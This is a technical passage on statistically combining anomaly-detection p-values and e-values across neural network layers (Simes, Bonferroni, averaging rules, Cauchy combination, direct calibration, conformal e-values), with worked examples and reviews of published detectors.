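The two-layer failure above needed an odd pattern of dependence, and the p-values of real layers might plausibly rise and fall together instead. Simes' test needs no correction under a condition of this kind called positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. To define it, call a set of p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of the set. For example, the lists in which every layer's p-value is above 0.05 form an increasing set. The p-values are PRDS if, for every true null hypothesis i and every increasing set, the probability of landing in the set given pᵢ never falls as pᵢ rises. Loosely, learning that one layer looks more normal never makes it less likely that the layers as a whole look normal.

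Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values are PRDS, but their theorem concerns many inputs evaluated with one score. The new normal inputs are independent of one another, so their p-values are linked only through the calibration set. This link shifts all the p-values in the same direction. If the calibration scores happen to be high, for example, every new input looks more normal. Because this is true of any detector, the theorem holds for any detector, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can limit false discoveries across a batch of inputs.

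When many scores come from one input, their dependence arises through the network and can be positive or negative. For example, if a network rescales its activations to a fixed length, a large projection on one direction leaves less room for the others, so two features can easily be negatively related. Magesh and colleagues state that PRDS fails for their scores because the p-values are highly dependent through the common input. That reason seems insufficient, since identical p-values are completely dependent and still satisfy PRDS. However, we lack a proof that PRDS holds for a given network, and without one the uncorrected test has no guarantee.

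PRDS is also hard to check from data, because it must hold for every increasing set. An engineer with enough normal inputs can more easily measure the merged score's false alarm rate, and calibrating that score directly avoids the correction for dependence.

### Averaging p-values

Vovk and Wang studied rules that average the p-values and multiply the average by a constant that makes the result valid under any dependence.

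| Average | Formula | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + … + p_K)/K | 2 |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ · … · p_K)^(1/K) | e ≈ 2.72 |
| Harmonic mean | K/(1/p₁ + … + 1/p_K) | e ln K, for K above 2 |

The factor of 2 is an older result by Rüschendorf with a simple explanation. Let A be the event that a normal input has an arithmetic mean of at most t, and let a be the probability of A. Within A, the average of p₁ is at least a/2, the value it takes when A contains exactly the inputs with p₁ between 0 and a. The same is true of every other layer, so the arithmetic mean also averages at least a/2 within A. Since the arithmetic mean never exceeds t within A, a/2 ≤ t, and the false alarm rate a is at most 2t.

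Multiplying the mean p-value by a factor smaller than 2 does not give a valid p-value in general. Suppose there are two layers, and p₂ = α − p₁ whenever p₁ is below α. The mean is then exactly α/2 with probability α.

The same argument gives the factor e for the geometric mean. The average of ln p over the interval from 0 to a is ln a − 1, so ln a − 1 ≤ ln t and a ≤ e·t. Fisher's statistic depends on the p-values only through their geometric mean, so this rule is Fisher's method with a threshold that is valid under any dependence. For ten p-values and a 5% target, Fisher's method flags an input if the geometric mean is at most 0.208, while this rule lowers the threshold to 0.05/e, or 0.018.

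The argument fails for the harmonic mean because 1/p grows so fast near zero that its average is infinite. Vovk and Wang use a different bound, which gives a constant that grows with K. The constant e ln K is simple but not the smallest possible. For ten or more p-values, 2 ln K is enough, and for 50 or more, 1.7 ln K is enough.

These averages are affected very differently by a single extreme layer. Suppose there are 32 layers, the target is 1%, and 31 of the p-values are 0.5. The arithmetic rule can't flag the input however small the remaining p-value is, because one p-value above 0.16 is enough to push the mean past its limit of 0.005. The geometric rule would need the remaining p-value to be at most about 10⁻⁶⁹, which no calibration set could provide. The harmonic rule with the constant e ln K needs it to be at most about 0.00003, and Bonferroni needs at most about 0.0003.

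A voting rule is also valid. Rüger showed that (K/k)·p₍k₎, where p₍k₎ is the kth smallest of the K layers' p-values, is a valid p-value for any k fixed in advance. The number of layers with p-values of at most kα/K has a mean of at most kα, so by Markov's inequality it reaches k with probability at most α. With 32 layers and a 1% target, an engineer can flag inputs for which at least 16 layers have p-values of 0.005 or less.

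### Improving the rules at no cost

Vovk, Wang and Wang call a valid merging rule admissible if no other valid rule gives a merged p-value that is never larger and sometimes smaller. Bonferroni is admissible, but corrected Simes and the averages in the table above are not, so an engineer can replace those with rules that raise more alarms under the same guarantee.

The replacement for corrected Simes comes from the proof with points. That proof bounds the probability that the total reaches 1, so flagging every input whose total reaches 1 is just as safe as using corrected Simes, which flags only some of them. With 11 scores, suppose three p-values fall in the fourth band and two in the eighth. The total is 3/4 + 2/8 = 1, so the new rule flags the input. Corrected Simes doesn't, because it would need a fourth p-value in the fourth band or three more in the eighth. The new rule is strictly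 better whenever K is at least 4, and Vovk and colleagues report a very substantial improvement in their simulations.

The averaging rules can be improved by preventing layers with large p-values from cancelling evidence from the rest. At level α, the improved arithmetic rule gives each of the K layers 1 − p/α points if its p-value is below α and none otherwise, and flags the input if the total reaches K/2. The original rule uses the same formula and threshold, but p-values above α earn negative points. The improved rule still needs more than half of the layers to have p-values below α, because no layer can earn more than one point.

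Vovk and colleagues also prove that a rule that treats all layers alike and is valid under any dependence can never give a merged p-value below that of uncorrected Simes. Consider the p-values 0.004, 0.008 and 0.012, for which Simes gives 0.012. Suppose that 1.2% of normal inputs have these three p-values in random order across the layers, and that all other inputs have p-values of 1. Each layer's p-value is then valid, because it is at most 0.004 for 0.4% of inputs, at most 0.008 for 0.8% and at most 0.012 for 1.2%. A rule that treats the layers alike gives that 1.2% of inputs the same merged p-value, which must be at least 0.012 to be valid.

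### The Cauchy combination

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, proposed a rule that many geneticists now use to combine correlated tests. It transforms each p-value and takes an average,

T = w₁ tan((0.5 − p₁)π) + … + w_K tan((0.5 − p_K)π),

with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The merged p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. For a uniform p-value, each transformed term follows the standard Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. An average of independent standard Cauchy variables is again standard Cauchy, and so, trivially, is an average of identical ones. The rule is therefore exact in both cases with no correction factor.

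Between these extremes, it is only approximately valid. Liu and Xie assume that every pair of test statistics is jointly Gaussian, and prove that the ratio of the actual false alarm rate to the target tends to 1 as the target tends to 0. The theorem gives no bound for a target of 5% or 1%.

*Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test* (Ota, 2026) examines the false alarm rate at a fixed target when one hidden factor influences all the scores. The factor shifts every score slightly in the same direction, which has a large effect on the few most extreme scores, and these dominate T. The effect grows with the number of p-values. In simulations with 20,000 p-values and a correlation of about 0.1 between scores, the false alarm rate at a nominal 5% exceeded 15%. Monitors with thousands of sparse autoencoder features are in this range. Ota's correction, which raises the threshold according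 to the estimated correlation, kept the rate below about 7.5%, but it assumes the same one-factor model.

The Gaussian assumption also excludes tail dependence, where extreme scores tend to occur together. Unless two Gaussian scores are perfectly correlated, a sufficiently extreme value of one is unlikely to come with an equally extreme value of the other. But tail dependence seems likely in networks, since an unusual but non-anomalous input could produce extreme scores at many layers. Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025) allow for it in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*. They prove that, as the target false-alarm rate tends to 0, the Cauchy rule doesn't exceed it but is often conservative, while the plain harmonic mean, without any constant, meets it exactly.

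The second result is consistent with the harmonic mean needing a factor of roughly ln K in general. Chakraborty and colleagues fix one pattern of dependence and then let the target shrink, whereas the factor covers the worst pattern for the target in use. A monitor with a fixed 1% target therefore needs the factor to have a guarantee.

These approximate rules may also add little power. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) cites a proof that, without tail dependence, the rules become equivalent to Bonferroni as the target error rate shrinks.

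The Cauchy rule has a further problem with conformal p-values, which can equal exactly 1. A p-value near 1 contributes a large negative number, so p-values of 0.001 and 0.999 cancel and give a merged p-value of 0.5. A p-value of exactly 1 contributes minus infinity, which makes the merged p-value 1 regardless of the other layers' p-values. A sparse autoencoder latent has a conformal p-value of 1 whenever it is zero, so a single latent that is usually zero would prevent the monitor from flagging most inputs. The harmonic mean avoids this problem because a p-value of 1 adds only 1 to the sum of reciprocals.

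### Two inputs under every rule

Suppose a monitor checks three layers. One input gets the p-values 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20, with strong evidence at one layer and weaker evidence at another. Another input gets 0.02 at all three layers. The next table gives the merged p-values. For three layers, the Benjamini-Yekutieli factor is 11/6, and the improved version of corrected Simes is the same as the original.

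| Rule | Valid for | One loud layer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | any dependence | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Corrected Simes | any dependence | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | any dependence | 0.156 | 0.040 |
| Improved arithmetic | any dependence | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| Geometric mean × e | any dependence | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Improved geometric | any dependence | 0.040 | 0.0505 |
| Harmonic mean × e ln 3 | any dependence | 0.031 | 0.060 |
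| Improved harmonic | any dependence | 0.019 | 0.055 |
| Simes | independence or PRDS | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Cauchy, equal weights | approximately, at small targets | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Fisher | independence | 0.0016 | 0.0007 |

At a 5% target, Bonferroni and the harmonic rules flag only the input with the loud layer, while the arithmetic rules flag only the input on which the layers agree. The plain geometric rule flags neither. Its improved version flags the input with the loud layer and narrowly misses the other. Among the rules valid under any dependence, only corrected Simes flags both.

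Fisher's method produces such small p-values because it assumes the layers are independent. If the three layers were copies of one another, the input on which they agree would provide only as much evidence as a single p-value of 0.02, which is about 30 times Fisher's figure.

Vovk and Wang compared the averaging rules in simulations of correlated Gaussian tests. Bonferroni had the most power when the tests were nearly independent, and the arithmetic and geometric means did better when the tests were very similar. The harmonic mean almost always did poorly. Chen and colleagues calculated how much stricter each rule's threshold has to be to remain valid under every kind of dependence. For 50 p-values and a 1% target, the increases are as follows.

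| Rule | Compared with the threshold for independent p-values | Compared with the threshold for identical p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1.005 times | 50 times |
| Simes | 4.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Cauchy | 6.6 times | 6.6 times |
| Harmonic mean | 6.7 times | 6.6 times |
| Geometric mean | 70 times | 2.7 times |

Bonferroni therefore suits detectors that measure different things, and the geometric mean suits detectors that are near-copies of each other. Corrected Simes never loses as much power as either method does when used on the wrong kind of detectors, so it is a sensible choice for an engineer who doesn't know how similar the layers are. Bonferroni is still better if the engineer expects an anomaly to show at only one or two layers.

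The engineer has to choose the rule before seeing the p-values. Computing several merged p-values and keeping the smallest can multiply the false alarm rate by the number of rules tried. Running two rules, each at half the target false alarm rate, is safe by the union bound, but each rule then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm. With Bonferroni and the arithmetic mean, the merged p-values in the example become 0.024 for the loud layer and 0.080 for agreement, both larger than those from corrected Simes.

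## Can the combined score be calibrated directly?

An engineer who controls all the detectors doesn't have to merge p-values. The alternative is to combine the raw scores first and calibrate once, at the end:

1. Choose a function that turns an input's K layer scores into one number, with higher numbers meaning stranger.
2. Compute this number for each of the n calibration inputs.
3. Compute it for the new input, and rank it among the calibration numbers to get a single conformal p-value.

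The function can be the maximum, the sum, Fisher's statistic or the output of a trained classifier. It can use weights learned from known anomalies, because the guarantee concerns only normal inputs. The only condition is that the engineer fixes the function without using the calibration inputs. The combined number is then a score like any other, so the proof for a single detector applies unchanged.

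Calibration remains valid when layers are dependent, because only the inputs need to be exchangeable. Each calibration input contributes a full row of K scores. These scores depend on each other in the same way as a new normal input's scores, so the calibration numbers already reflect the dependence. For the ten identical layers on which Fisher's method had a false alarm rate of 20.8%, calibration would raise the threshold from 31.4 to about 59.9 and bring the rate back to the 5% target.

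### What a single calibration saves

Suppose ten layers give identical Gaussian scores, and an anomaly raises them all by two standard deviations. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, Bonferroni tests each layer at 0.5%, so a score must be 2.58 standard deviations above the mean to raise an alarm. The anomaly reaches that level 28% of the time. Calibrating the maximum directly lowers the threshold to 1.64 standard deviations, because the maximum of ten identical scores is the common score. The anomaly is then detected 64% of the time.

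The gain comes entirely from the dependence between layers. The next table adds two cases with independent layers, assuming enough calibration data to set the thresholds accurately.

| Ten layers, 5% target | Bonferroni | Maximum, calibrated | Sum, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical layers, all raised by 2 | 28% | 64% | 64% |
| Independent layers, all raised by 2 | 96.4% | 96.5% | over 99.9% |
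| Independent layers, one raised by 2 | 31.4% | 31.7% | 15.6% |

When layers are independent, calibrating the maximum score directly barely improves on Bonferroni. The choice between maximum and sum still matters, because the sum dilutes a strong anomaly signal that appears in only one layer.

The saving in calibration data doesn't depend on how the layers are related. At a 1% target with 32 layers, the minimum number of calibration inputs falls from 3,199 with Bonferroni to 99. If the guarantee must hold for the particular calibration set with 95% confidence, the minimum falls from 20,674 to 299. With 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, the first minimum is still 99, while Bonferroni needs more than 1.6 million inputs.

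A recent example from particle physics shows how much the choice of combining function can matter when every function is calibrated the same way. In *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte (2026) monitored a network that models the energy a photon deposits in a detector. The network turns each deposit into 504 numbers, which should be independent standard Gaussians for ordinary photons. They summed the squares of these numbers within each of 14 detector regions, standardized each sum, and used the largest as the score. A single conformal p-value for this score accounts for the number of regions and the correlations between them.

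The anomalies were heavy particles that decay into two photons at the detector's front face. With thresholds set so that 0.1% of ordinary photons raised an alarm, the sum of all 504 squares detected 42% of the anomalies, the largest of three sums over whole detector layers detected 50%, and the largest of the 14 regional sums detected 96%. The network's own likelihood, the score used in earlier work, detected under 1%. For this comparison, Mendiratta and colleagues set the thresholds on the test photons, so these figures carry no finite-sample guarantee. Bonferroni over the 14 regions would have needed at least 13,999 calibration photons to raise any alarm at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, while calibrating the largest regional sum directly needs at least 999. They calibrated separately in five energy ranges, so these minimums apply to each range.

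### The normalisation trap

Raw scores from different layers aren't comparable, so engineers put them on a common scale before taking a maximum or sum, often by replacing each score with its rank among normal inputs. The guarantee fails if the same normal inputs also set the final threshold.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 calibration inputs and scores from 32 independent layers. At each layer, the engineer converts every score, including the calibration inputs' own, into a conformal p-value. The engineer then takes each input's smallest p-value as its combined result, and ranks the new input's result among those of the calibration inputs. The calibration input with the highest score at a layer counts itself, so its p-value there is (1 + 1)/1001 = 2/1001. A new input with a higher score gets 1/1001, which is lower than any calibration input can get. So a new input that scores higher than every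 calibration input at even one layer ranks as more anomalous than all of them. A normal input does this with probability 1 − (1000/1001)³² ≈ 3.1%, so the false alarm rate is at least 3.1% even if the target is 1% or 0.1%.

The problem grows with the number of detectors. With 16,384 independent features and 10,000 calibration inputs, about 81% of normal inputs would exceed every calibration score on at least one feature. Real features are dependent, so the rate would be lower, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

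Published methods can make this mistake. In *Max-Rank*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023) adapt a classical procedure by Westfall and Young, which compares each test statistic with the distribution of the largest one. The adapted procedure ranks the calibration inputs on each test, records each input's highest rank across tests, and sets every test's threshold from those highest ranks. They present it as controlling the family-wise error rate with no assumptions beyond those of conformal prediction. But in the 32-layer example with a 1% target, the algorithm sets each layer's threshold at that layer's highest calibration score, and the false alarm rate is again 3.1%. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the rate falls to about 1.3%, so the error is minor when calibration inputs greatly outnumber tests.

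One of two repairs is a second split, in which the engineer uses one sample of normal inputs to set the scale at each layer and a fresh sample to calibrate the combined score. Neither the calibration inputs nor new inputs then affect the scales.

The other repair keeps a single sample but includes the new input in the normalisation. Each of the n + 1 inputs is ranked among all n + 1, so they are all treated the same way. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states the general rule, taken from Marandon and colleagues, that a score function can be built from calibration and test points together as long as shuffling those points leaves the function unchanged. The monitor has to repeat the ranking for every new input, but this takes little computation because one additional input moves each calibration rank by at most one place.

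Both repairs restore the guarantee, but using ranks can still reduce detection power. Among 1,001 inputs and 32 independent layers, about 31 inputs have the most extreme score at some layer, and they all tie for the smallest combined value. A new input among them gets a p-value of about 0.03, so a monitor with a 1% target could never flag anything. The minimum of 99 calibration inputs is therefore enough only if the combined score has few ties at the top. Standardizing each layer's scores with a mean and standard deviation estimated on the separate sample avoids most ties, because it doesn't cap how extreme a score can be.

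### Two early systems for image classifiers

Two systems from 2021 combine evidence across the layers of image classifiers, and differ mainly in how they treat calibration data. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) presents one of them, called JTLA. At each layer, JTLA finds the labelled normal images whose activations are closest to the new image's, and counts how many belong to each class. The layer's score measures how far these counts differ from the usual counts for the class the network predicted. JTLA converts the scores into p-values for single layers, and optionally for pairs of layers, then combines the p-values with Fisher's method or an alternative.

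Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on three image datasets against five other detectors. It did best in almost all tests with adversarial images. On unfamiliar images, it beat the two detectors that were also trained without anomalies, but not the Mahalanobis detector, which was trained on some anomalies.

JTLA has no proven false alarm rate. It sets its threshold on the same normal images that supply the p-values, which is the normalisation trap. Raghuram and colleagues say only that the detector will accept normal inputs with a probability close to the target. Their experiments don't show how close, because they used ranking metrics, which don't use a threshold.

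Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, object that JTLA's output is not a valid p-value because Fisher's method ignores the dependence between layers. This is true, but it would be harmless if the final threshold came from fresh inputs. Their own system, MaSF, also applies Fisher's method to dependent layers. Its name stands for the three steps it uses to combine evidence:

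- **Max:** a convolutional layer produces many grids of numbers, called channels, and MaSF takes the largest number in each.
- **Simes:** it converts each of these numbers into a p-value using the training images of one class, and merges the channels of a layer with Simes' test.
- **Fisher:** it converts each layer's result into a p-value, again using the training images, and combines the layers with Fisher's statistic.

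A separate set of validation images then calibrates the final statistic. The p-values in the earlier steps needn't be valid, because they only help define a score.

MaSF computes one final p-value per class, and Haroush and colleagues prove two bounds on its false alarm rate. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the p-values for all classes are at most α, the false alarm rate is at most α under any dependence between channels and layers. If it checks only the class that the network predicts, the bound is α times the network's accuracy, plus the network's error rate. For a network that is right 95% of the time and an α of 5%, this allows a false alarm rate of up to 9.75%. The error rate is added because the monitor compares misclassified images with images of the wrong class. An engineer could remove this term by grouping the calibration images by predicted class instead of true class,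 since new images and calibration images would then be grouped by the same rule.

In their main benchmark, Haroush and colleagues estimated every distribution from the training images to match earlier work, so the guarantee did not hold. They also ran the valid procedure, with 800 held-out images per class for calibration and 200 to check the result, and the final p-values were close to uniform. Keeping the guarantee caused almost no loss of power. Across six pairs of normal and anomalous datasets, each with two networks, MaSF detected an average of 98.1% of anomalies with either procedure, at a 5% false alarm rate.

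Dependence can still reduce power. MaSF did slightly worse than a competitor on some tests with DenseNet, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. Haroush and colleagues suggest that these connections make the layer scores more correlated, so Fisher's statistic varies more on normal images and needs a higher threshold.

### Combining contrastive scores

Reehorst and Schniter combined up to 24 scores from networks trained mainly by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image as belonging together. They computed six kinds of score on each image at four rotations. Using the training images, they converted each score into a value a that follows a standard Gaussian on normal images, with higher values meaning stranger. They then derived a statistic from a simple model, in which an anomaly raises the mean of every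 a by at least a small amount ε, set at 0.25. Each score contributes

- a²/2 if a is at least ε
- εa − ε²/2 otherwise.

A score three standard deviations above its mean adds 4.5, while a score three standard deviations below its mean subtracts only 0.78. This prevents a layer that looks unusually normal from cancelling one that looks very strange, which would happen in a plain sum.

The model also treats the 24 scores as independent, although Reehorst and Schniter don't believe they are. But they use the model only to choose the statistic. They then set the threshold on a separate validation set, which gives a calibration-conditional guarantee that holds however the scores are related. When they modeled the correlations instead, the detector ranked anomalies worse. Average AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.931 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and from 0.993 to 0.979 with house numbers.

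The experiments set each method's threshold on the test images, so they compare power at equal false alarm rates but don't test the guarantee. They also show how the classical rules perform without a correction for dependence. The table gives average detection rates for the 24 scores.

| Statistic | CIFAR-10 normal, 5% false alarms | House numbers normal, 5% false alarms | One CIFAR-10 class held out as anomalous, 25% false alarms |
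|---|---|---|---|
| Reehorst and Schniter's | 86.2% | 97.8% | 75.2% |
| Fisher | 86.2% | 97.8% | 73.3% |
| Sum of Gaussian values | 86.3% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| Simes | 80.1% | 95.2% | 74.3% |
| Smallest p-value | 79.2% | 94.9% | 73.3% |

The new statistic's advantage over Fisher's is small or absent. In the first two columns, using all the scores instead of mainly the most extreme ones matters more. But more scores aren't always better. On the held-out classes, combining only the four scores from a classifier trained with labels detected 80.3%, five percentage points more than combining all 24.

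### A minimum over several encoders

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) combines scores from different networks instead of different layers. The system runs three pretrained image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50) and fits two generative models for each, one on the encoder's raw output and one on a standardized version. Each model estimates how likely the output is among normal images. The system converts the six likelihoods into ranks, keeps the smaller rank for each encoder, ranks these minima again to put the encoders on the same scale, and takes the smallest of the three results.

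Dependence between the p-values does not affect a threshold calibrated on the combined score. Bhuyan lists it as a limitation because the formal guarantee of the minimum test requires independent p-values, and the rank correlations are 0.17 to 0.39 between encoders and about 0.92 between the two models for a single encoder. The guarantee for the calibrated threshold has a different gap, which is that the algorithm uses the same validation set for both rounds of ranking and for the threshold. With only six ranks per image, the excess error is probably under one percentage point for a validation set of a thousand or more, and a second split would remove it.

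Bhuyan proves that the minimum detects at least as many anomalies as the best single encoder at the same threshold. But the minimum of three values also falls below a given threshold more often on normal images. Matching the single encoder's false alarm rate therefore requires a stricter threshold, which the proof does not cover. The table shows the resulting loss in AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

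| Anomalies | Best single model | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.977 (CLIP) | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.964 (DINOv2) | 0.942 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.981 (ResNet-50) | 0.963 |

The minimum rule always scores lower than the specialist, but each specialist does badly on some kind of anomaly. DINOv2, for example, scores only 0.57 on corrupted images, barely better than chance. The rule is useful to an engineer who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect, but its score can be well below the specialist's. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, CLIP alone reaches 0.903 on house numbers, while the minimum rule reaches 0.806.

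### What direct calibration gives up

The guarantee applies only to one fixed combining function. If an engineer changes a weight, drops a noisy layer or replaces the maximum with a sum, the old threshold no longer applies. If the engineer tries several functions on the calibration set and keeps the one that catches the most known anomalies, this creates the same selection bias described earlier for choosing a layer, and again requires a separate sample.

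Adding a detector means recalibrating the combined score. If the engineer has stored every layer score for every calibration input, only the new detector has to run on those inputs. But if the inputs were private conversations that the company has since deleted, the engineer needs a new calibration set. With Bonferroni, the new detector can have its own calibration set, and the existing detectors only need slightly stricter thresholds.

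All detectors must also score the same calibration inputs, because the method learns the dependence between their scores from those inputs. Two vendors who each calibrate a detector on confidential data can exchange p-values and merge them, but they can't calibrate a joint score without a shared set of normal inputs. A detector that runs on only some inputs, such as long prompts, needs a fixed rule for filling in its missing scores, and the same rule must apply to calibration and new inputs.

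Finally, the p-value is evidence only about whether the input as a whole is normal, so a small p-value from Fisher's statistic doesn't identify the layers responsible. With the maximum, an engineer can list every layer whose normalised score exceeds the threshold for the maximum. The chance of wrongly naming any layer then stays within the target, provided that the unaffected layers' scores keep the joint distribution they have on normal inputs. This condition is hard to meet in a network, because a disturbance at one layer passes into the layers after it.

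## What do e-values add?

Direct calibration requires every detector to score the same normal inputs. Bonferroni doesn't, but it uses only the most anomalous layer. E-values measure evidence, and an engineer can average them across detectors without applying a correction factor or knowing how the detectors depend on each other. However, they often require stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

### A bet against the input being normal

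Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain an e-value as the payoff of a bet. Before seeing an input, a sceptic who doubts that it is normal pays one dollar for a contract that pays E dollars, where E depends on the input and is never negative. E is an e-value if it averages at most 1 over normal inputs, so that the seller doesn't lose money on average when inputs are normal. A payoff of one dollar is no evidence either way. A payoff of 50 dollars means that either the input is anomalous or the sceptic was lucky.

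Markov's inequality limits how often luck can do this. Suppose a monitor flags an input when E ≥ 1/a. Count 1 for a flagged input and 0 for any other. The count never exceeds aE, because aE is at least 1 when the monitor raises an alarm and at least 0 when it doesn't. Averaging over normal inputs gives

P(E ≥ 1/a) ≤ a · (average of E) ≤ a.

A 5% false alarm rate therefore needs a threshold of 20, and a 1% rate needs 100.

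The bound is exact only if E always equals either 0 or 1/a and averages 1. Any other e-value raises false alarms less often than the bound allows. If E equals 3 on many normal inputs, for example, those values use up part of the permitted average of 1 but are too small to cause an alarm.

Markov's inequality also shows that 1/E is a p-value. But 1/p is not an e-value, because its average is infinite when p is uniform. Ramdas and Wang explain why in terms of bets. For any t fixed in advance, a contract that pays 1/t when p ≤ t is fair. If the sceptic could choose the best of these contracts after seeing p, the payoff would be 1/p.

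### Why averages are safe and products are not

Take K e-values and nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For a normal input, the weighted average has expectation

w₁ · (average of E₁) + … + w_K · (average of E_K) ≤ w₁ + … + w_K = 1,

so it is an e-value too. Dependence between layers plays no part, because expectations add whatever the dependence.

The engineer must fix the weights before seeing the layers' e-values. Suppose two layers each give an e-value of 20 on 5% of normal inputs and 0 on the rest, and never give 20 on the same input. If the engineer puts all the weight on whichever layer gives the larger value, the combined value is 20 on 10% of normal inputs. It then averages 2 on normal inputs, above the maximum of 1 allowed for an e-value, and the false alarm rate is twice the 5% target.

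Vovk and Wang (2020) prove in *E-values* that the plain average is essentially the only useful rule that treats all detectors alike and stays valid under every kind of dependence between them. Suppose the detectors on three layers give 30, 6 and 0, which average 12, and some other rule returns 15. Suppose also that one normal input in 12 produces these three values, in random order across the layers, and the others produce only zeros. Each layer's value then averages 12/12 = 1 over normal inputs, which is the most an e-value may average, but the other rule's result averages at least 15/12, so it isn't a valid e-value.

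Multiplying e-values quickly turns several moderate values into a large one, but it can raise the false alarm rate when layers are dependent. Suppose a layer's e-value is 5 on 20% of normal inputs and 0 on the rest, and a second layer is an exact copy. The product is 25 on the same 20% of inputs, so its mean is 5, above the limit of 1 for an e-value. A monitor with a threshold of 20 would then have a false alarm rate of 20% instead of at most 5%. The average of the two e-values never exceeds 5, so it would raise no false alarms.

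If the layers were independent, both bets would pay on only 4% of normal inputs, and the product would average 25 × 0.04 = 1. The product also averages at most 1 under a weaker condition, that the second e-value averages at most 1 whatever the value of the first. The sceptic can then stake the winnings from the first bet on a second fair bet. Evidence that arrives over time often satisfies this condition. To check it for layers processing the same input, the engineer would need to know how each layer's score is distributed given the earlier layers' scores, which ordinary calibration doesn't provide.

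### Two e-values from one calibration set

The simplest conformal e-value equals n + 1 if the new input scores above all n calibration inputs, and 0 otherwise. We can find its expectation by computing it for each of the n + 1 inputs in turn, as if that input were the new one. If there are no ties, exactly one of these values is n + 1 and the rest are 0, so they add up to n + 1. If the new input is normal, it is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, so all n + 1 values have the same expectation, which must be 1. If inputs tie for the highest score, every value is 0, so ties can only lower the expectation.

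The alternative uses the size of the scores, which must be nonnegative. If S is the new score and S₁, …, Sₙ are the calibration scores, then

E = (n + 1) · S / (S₁ + … + Sₙ + S).

Balinsky and Balinsky (2024), in *Enhancing Conformal Prediction Using E-Test Statistics*, prove by the same argument that this ratio has expectation 1. The n + 1 ratios, one for each input, share a denominator and sum to n + 1. If every score is 0, the ratio is set to 1. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, describe the method as comparing the new score with the average of all the scores instead of comparing ranks.

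*Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) shows by differentiation that, for fixed calibration scores, the ratio never falls as S rises. It approaches n + 1 as S grows, and equals n + 1 only if every calibration score is 0 and S is not. Both e-values therefore have the same upper limit. Like conformal p-values, they have only a marginal guarantee, so their expectation can exceed 1 for some calibration sets.

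*Cross-conformal e-prediction* (Vovk, 2020) gives the general recipe for e-values. Any procedure works if it assigns the n + 1 inputs nonnegative numbers that average at most 1 and does not use the inputs' order. Vovk traces the idea to the 1990s, when he, Gammerman and Vapnik used support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on only some of the training examples. Their method divided the total e-value equally among those examples and gave the others zero.

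The nine calibration scores from the earlier example add up to 378. A new score of 75 has a ratio of 10 × 75/(378 + 75) = 1.7, and a score of 7,500 has a ratio of 9.5. Both scores have a conformal p-value of 0.1 and an all-or-nothing e-value of 10. The ratio differs between the two inputs, but it is low for the score of 75 because normal scores are themselves far from zero.

This weakness can make the raw ratio useless. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. With 1,000 calibration inputs, an e-value of 20 requires a score about 20.4 times the calibration average, or roughly 83,500, whereas ranking flags an input at about 4,250.

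It helps to rescale the scores, as Ramdas and Wang do by replacing each score L with exp(rL) − exp(rL*), where L* is the lowest of the n + 1 scores and r is a positive number fixed in advance. A larger r makes the highest scores dominate the sum, and as r goes to infinity, the ratio approaches the all-or-nothing e-value. An engineer unsure which r to use can average the e-values for several choices. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) similarly averages e-values from three transformations of a correctness estimate by default.

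For a single detector, though, no choice of r beats ranking. After division by S, every score at least as large as S is at least 1, so the number of such scores is at most the sum of all scores divided by S. Dividing both quantities by n + 1 gives p ≤ 1/E. The conformal p-value therefore flags every input that the ratio flags at the same target.

Balinsky and Balinsky compared ranking with the ratio on images of handwritten digits. They used a classifier's loss to reject implausible labels for each image, with 5,000 calibration images and a 5% target. Ranking rejected labels with a loss above 0.0247, while the ratio rejected only those with a loss of at least 1.5002. Ranking left 238 of 5,000 test images with no acceptable label, close to the 5% allowed, and the ratio left none. However, 56 images had more than one acceptable label under the ratio, which never happened under ranking.

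### Where the evidence goes

If a detector supplies only a p-value, we can still include it in an average by converting the p-value to an e-value. Any decreasing function can do this conversion if the area under it between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One example is 1/(2√p), for which the area is exactly 1.

For the input with p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.20 at three layers, this conversion gives e-values of 7.9, 2.9 and 1.1. Their average is about 4.0, far below the 20 needed at a 5% target. Converting that average back gives a p-value of 0.25, whereas Bonferroni gave 0.012.

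Bonferroni is itself an average of e-values, so averaging is not the problem. For three layers, set each layer's e-value to 60 if its p-value is at most 0.05/3, and to 0 otherwise. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, and a single 60 brings the average to the threshold of 20. The points used earlier to improve Simes' test are also e-values, apart from a constant factor. Ramdas and Wang state that every admissible rule for merging arbitrarily dependent p-values works by averaging e-values in this way.

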